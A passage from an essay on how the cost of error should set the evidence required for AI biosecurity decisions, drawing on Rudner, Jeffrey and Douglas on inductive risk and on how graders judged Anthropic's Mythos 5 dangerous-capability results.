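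Her argument is harder to apply to biology, where the evidence itself can help an attacker. Cotra accepts that investigators must leave some things out. METR described its methods in the Hugging Face investigation but did not publish its prompts or code. A similar compromise is possible for weapons tests. Under the reporting standard that McCaslin and colleagues proposed, developers would state what a test measured, how they ran it and how the result affected decisions. Most of that can be public even when the questions and answers cannot.

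The argument for acting on secret evidence is that if the most important evidence can never be public, officials limited to public evidence may have to wait for an attack. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* argues that a company that learns its model can explain new routes to biological weapons must tell biosecurity experts and government officials immediately. They can prepare defences without the public seeing the evidence. For an inexpensive precaution, the uncertainty may not matter, since even the bottom of the 31% to 75% range is far above the 2.5% threshold in the earlier example.

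A more burdensome measure needs stronger evidence. If a rule is worth imposing only when the claim is at least 50% likely, the range doesn't settle whether to impose it. The people it burdens will also want to contest the evidence. Anthropic could hardly do so in June, since by its account the government's order did not specify the concern. A company that filters its own product mostly burdens itself and its customers, who can go elsewhere. Secret evidence is therefore easier to defend as a reason for a company's own precautions than as the basis of a standard for everyone, which is the use that concerns Cotra.

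### How the cost of error sets the evidence required

Philosophers of science call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk. Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it must be depends on how bad a mistake would be. In his example, people should demand much more evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective.

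On this view, "Mythos 5 does not cross the threshold" needs stronger evidence than a similar claim about a model's skill at chess. Anthropic could not be very confident, so adding the biology filters was sensible. Engadget's *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research* reports that the company said it had also erred on the side of caution in every case of possible misuse because of the potential consequences. Caution is a good reason to ban an account, but it makes the ban weaker evidence that the user was building a weapon.

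Richard Jeffrey argued against Rudner in 1956 that scientists don't need to accept or reject claims, because they can report probabilities and let the people who must act decide what to do with them. Rudner had anticipated this objection and answered that settling on a probability means accepting the claim that the evidence supports it.

Heather Douglas gave a more practical answer in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000). She described studies of whether dioxins cause cancer in rats, in which pathologists disagreed about which slides of liver tissue showed tumours. Before anyone can calculate a probability, somebody has to decide whether to count a borderline slide as cancerous, which risks a false alarm, or as healthy, which risks missing a hazard.

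Graders of dangerous-capability tests face the same choice. Suppose they read 40 plans written with a model's help and find 10 clearly workable, 20 clearly unworkable and 10 in between. Graders who most fear missing a danger will count the in-between plans as workable and report 50%, while those who most fear a false alarm will report 25%. Both groups are honest, but a reader who sees only the percentage can't tell which kind of grader produced it.

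Anthropic made several such calls about Mythos 5. On one long virology task, the model scored 0.77, below both the 0.80 that the company considers notable and the 0.81 that Mythos Preview had scored. Anthropic took the cautious view that the model had not really lost ability, and attributed the lower score to shorter answers that skipped steps the graders rewarded. It also gave less weight to the model's impressive results in short exercises, a more reassuring reading, because AI systems tend to do worse in real work than in tests. Both readings are plausible, but someone with different fears could have made either call the other way.

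Douglas later argued that the consequences of a mistake can legitimately affect how much evidence people require but should not replace evidence. Outsiders can check whether a developer has respected that limit only if the developer publishes the doubtful cases and how it resolved them. It can often do so without describing a weapon. Anthropic could also have stated a probability that Mythos 5 crosses CB-2. A government that fears an attack more than Anthropic does could then have applied its own threshold to that probability.
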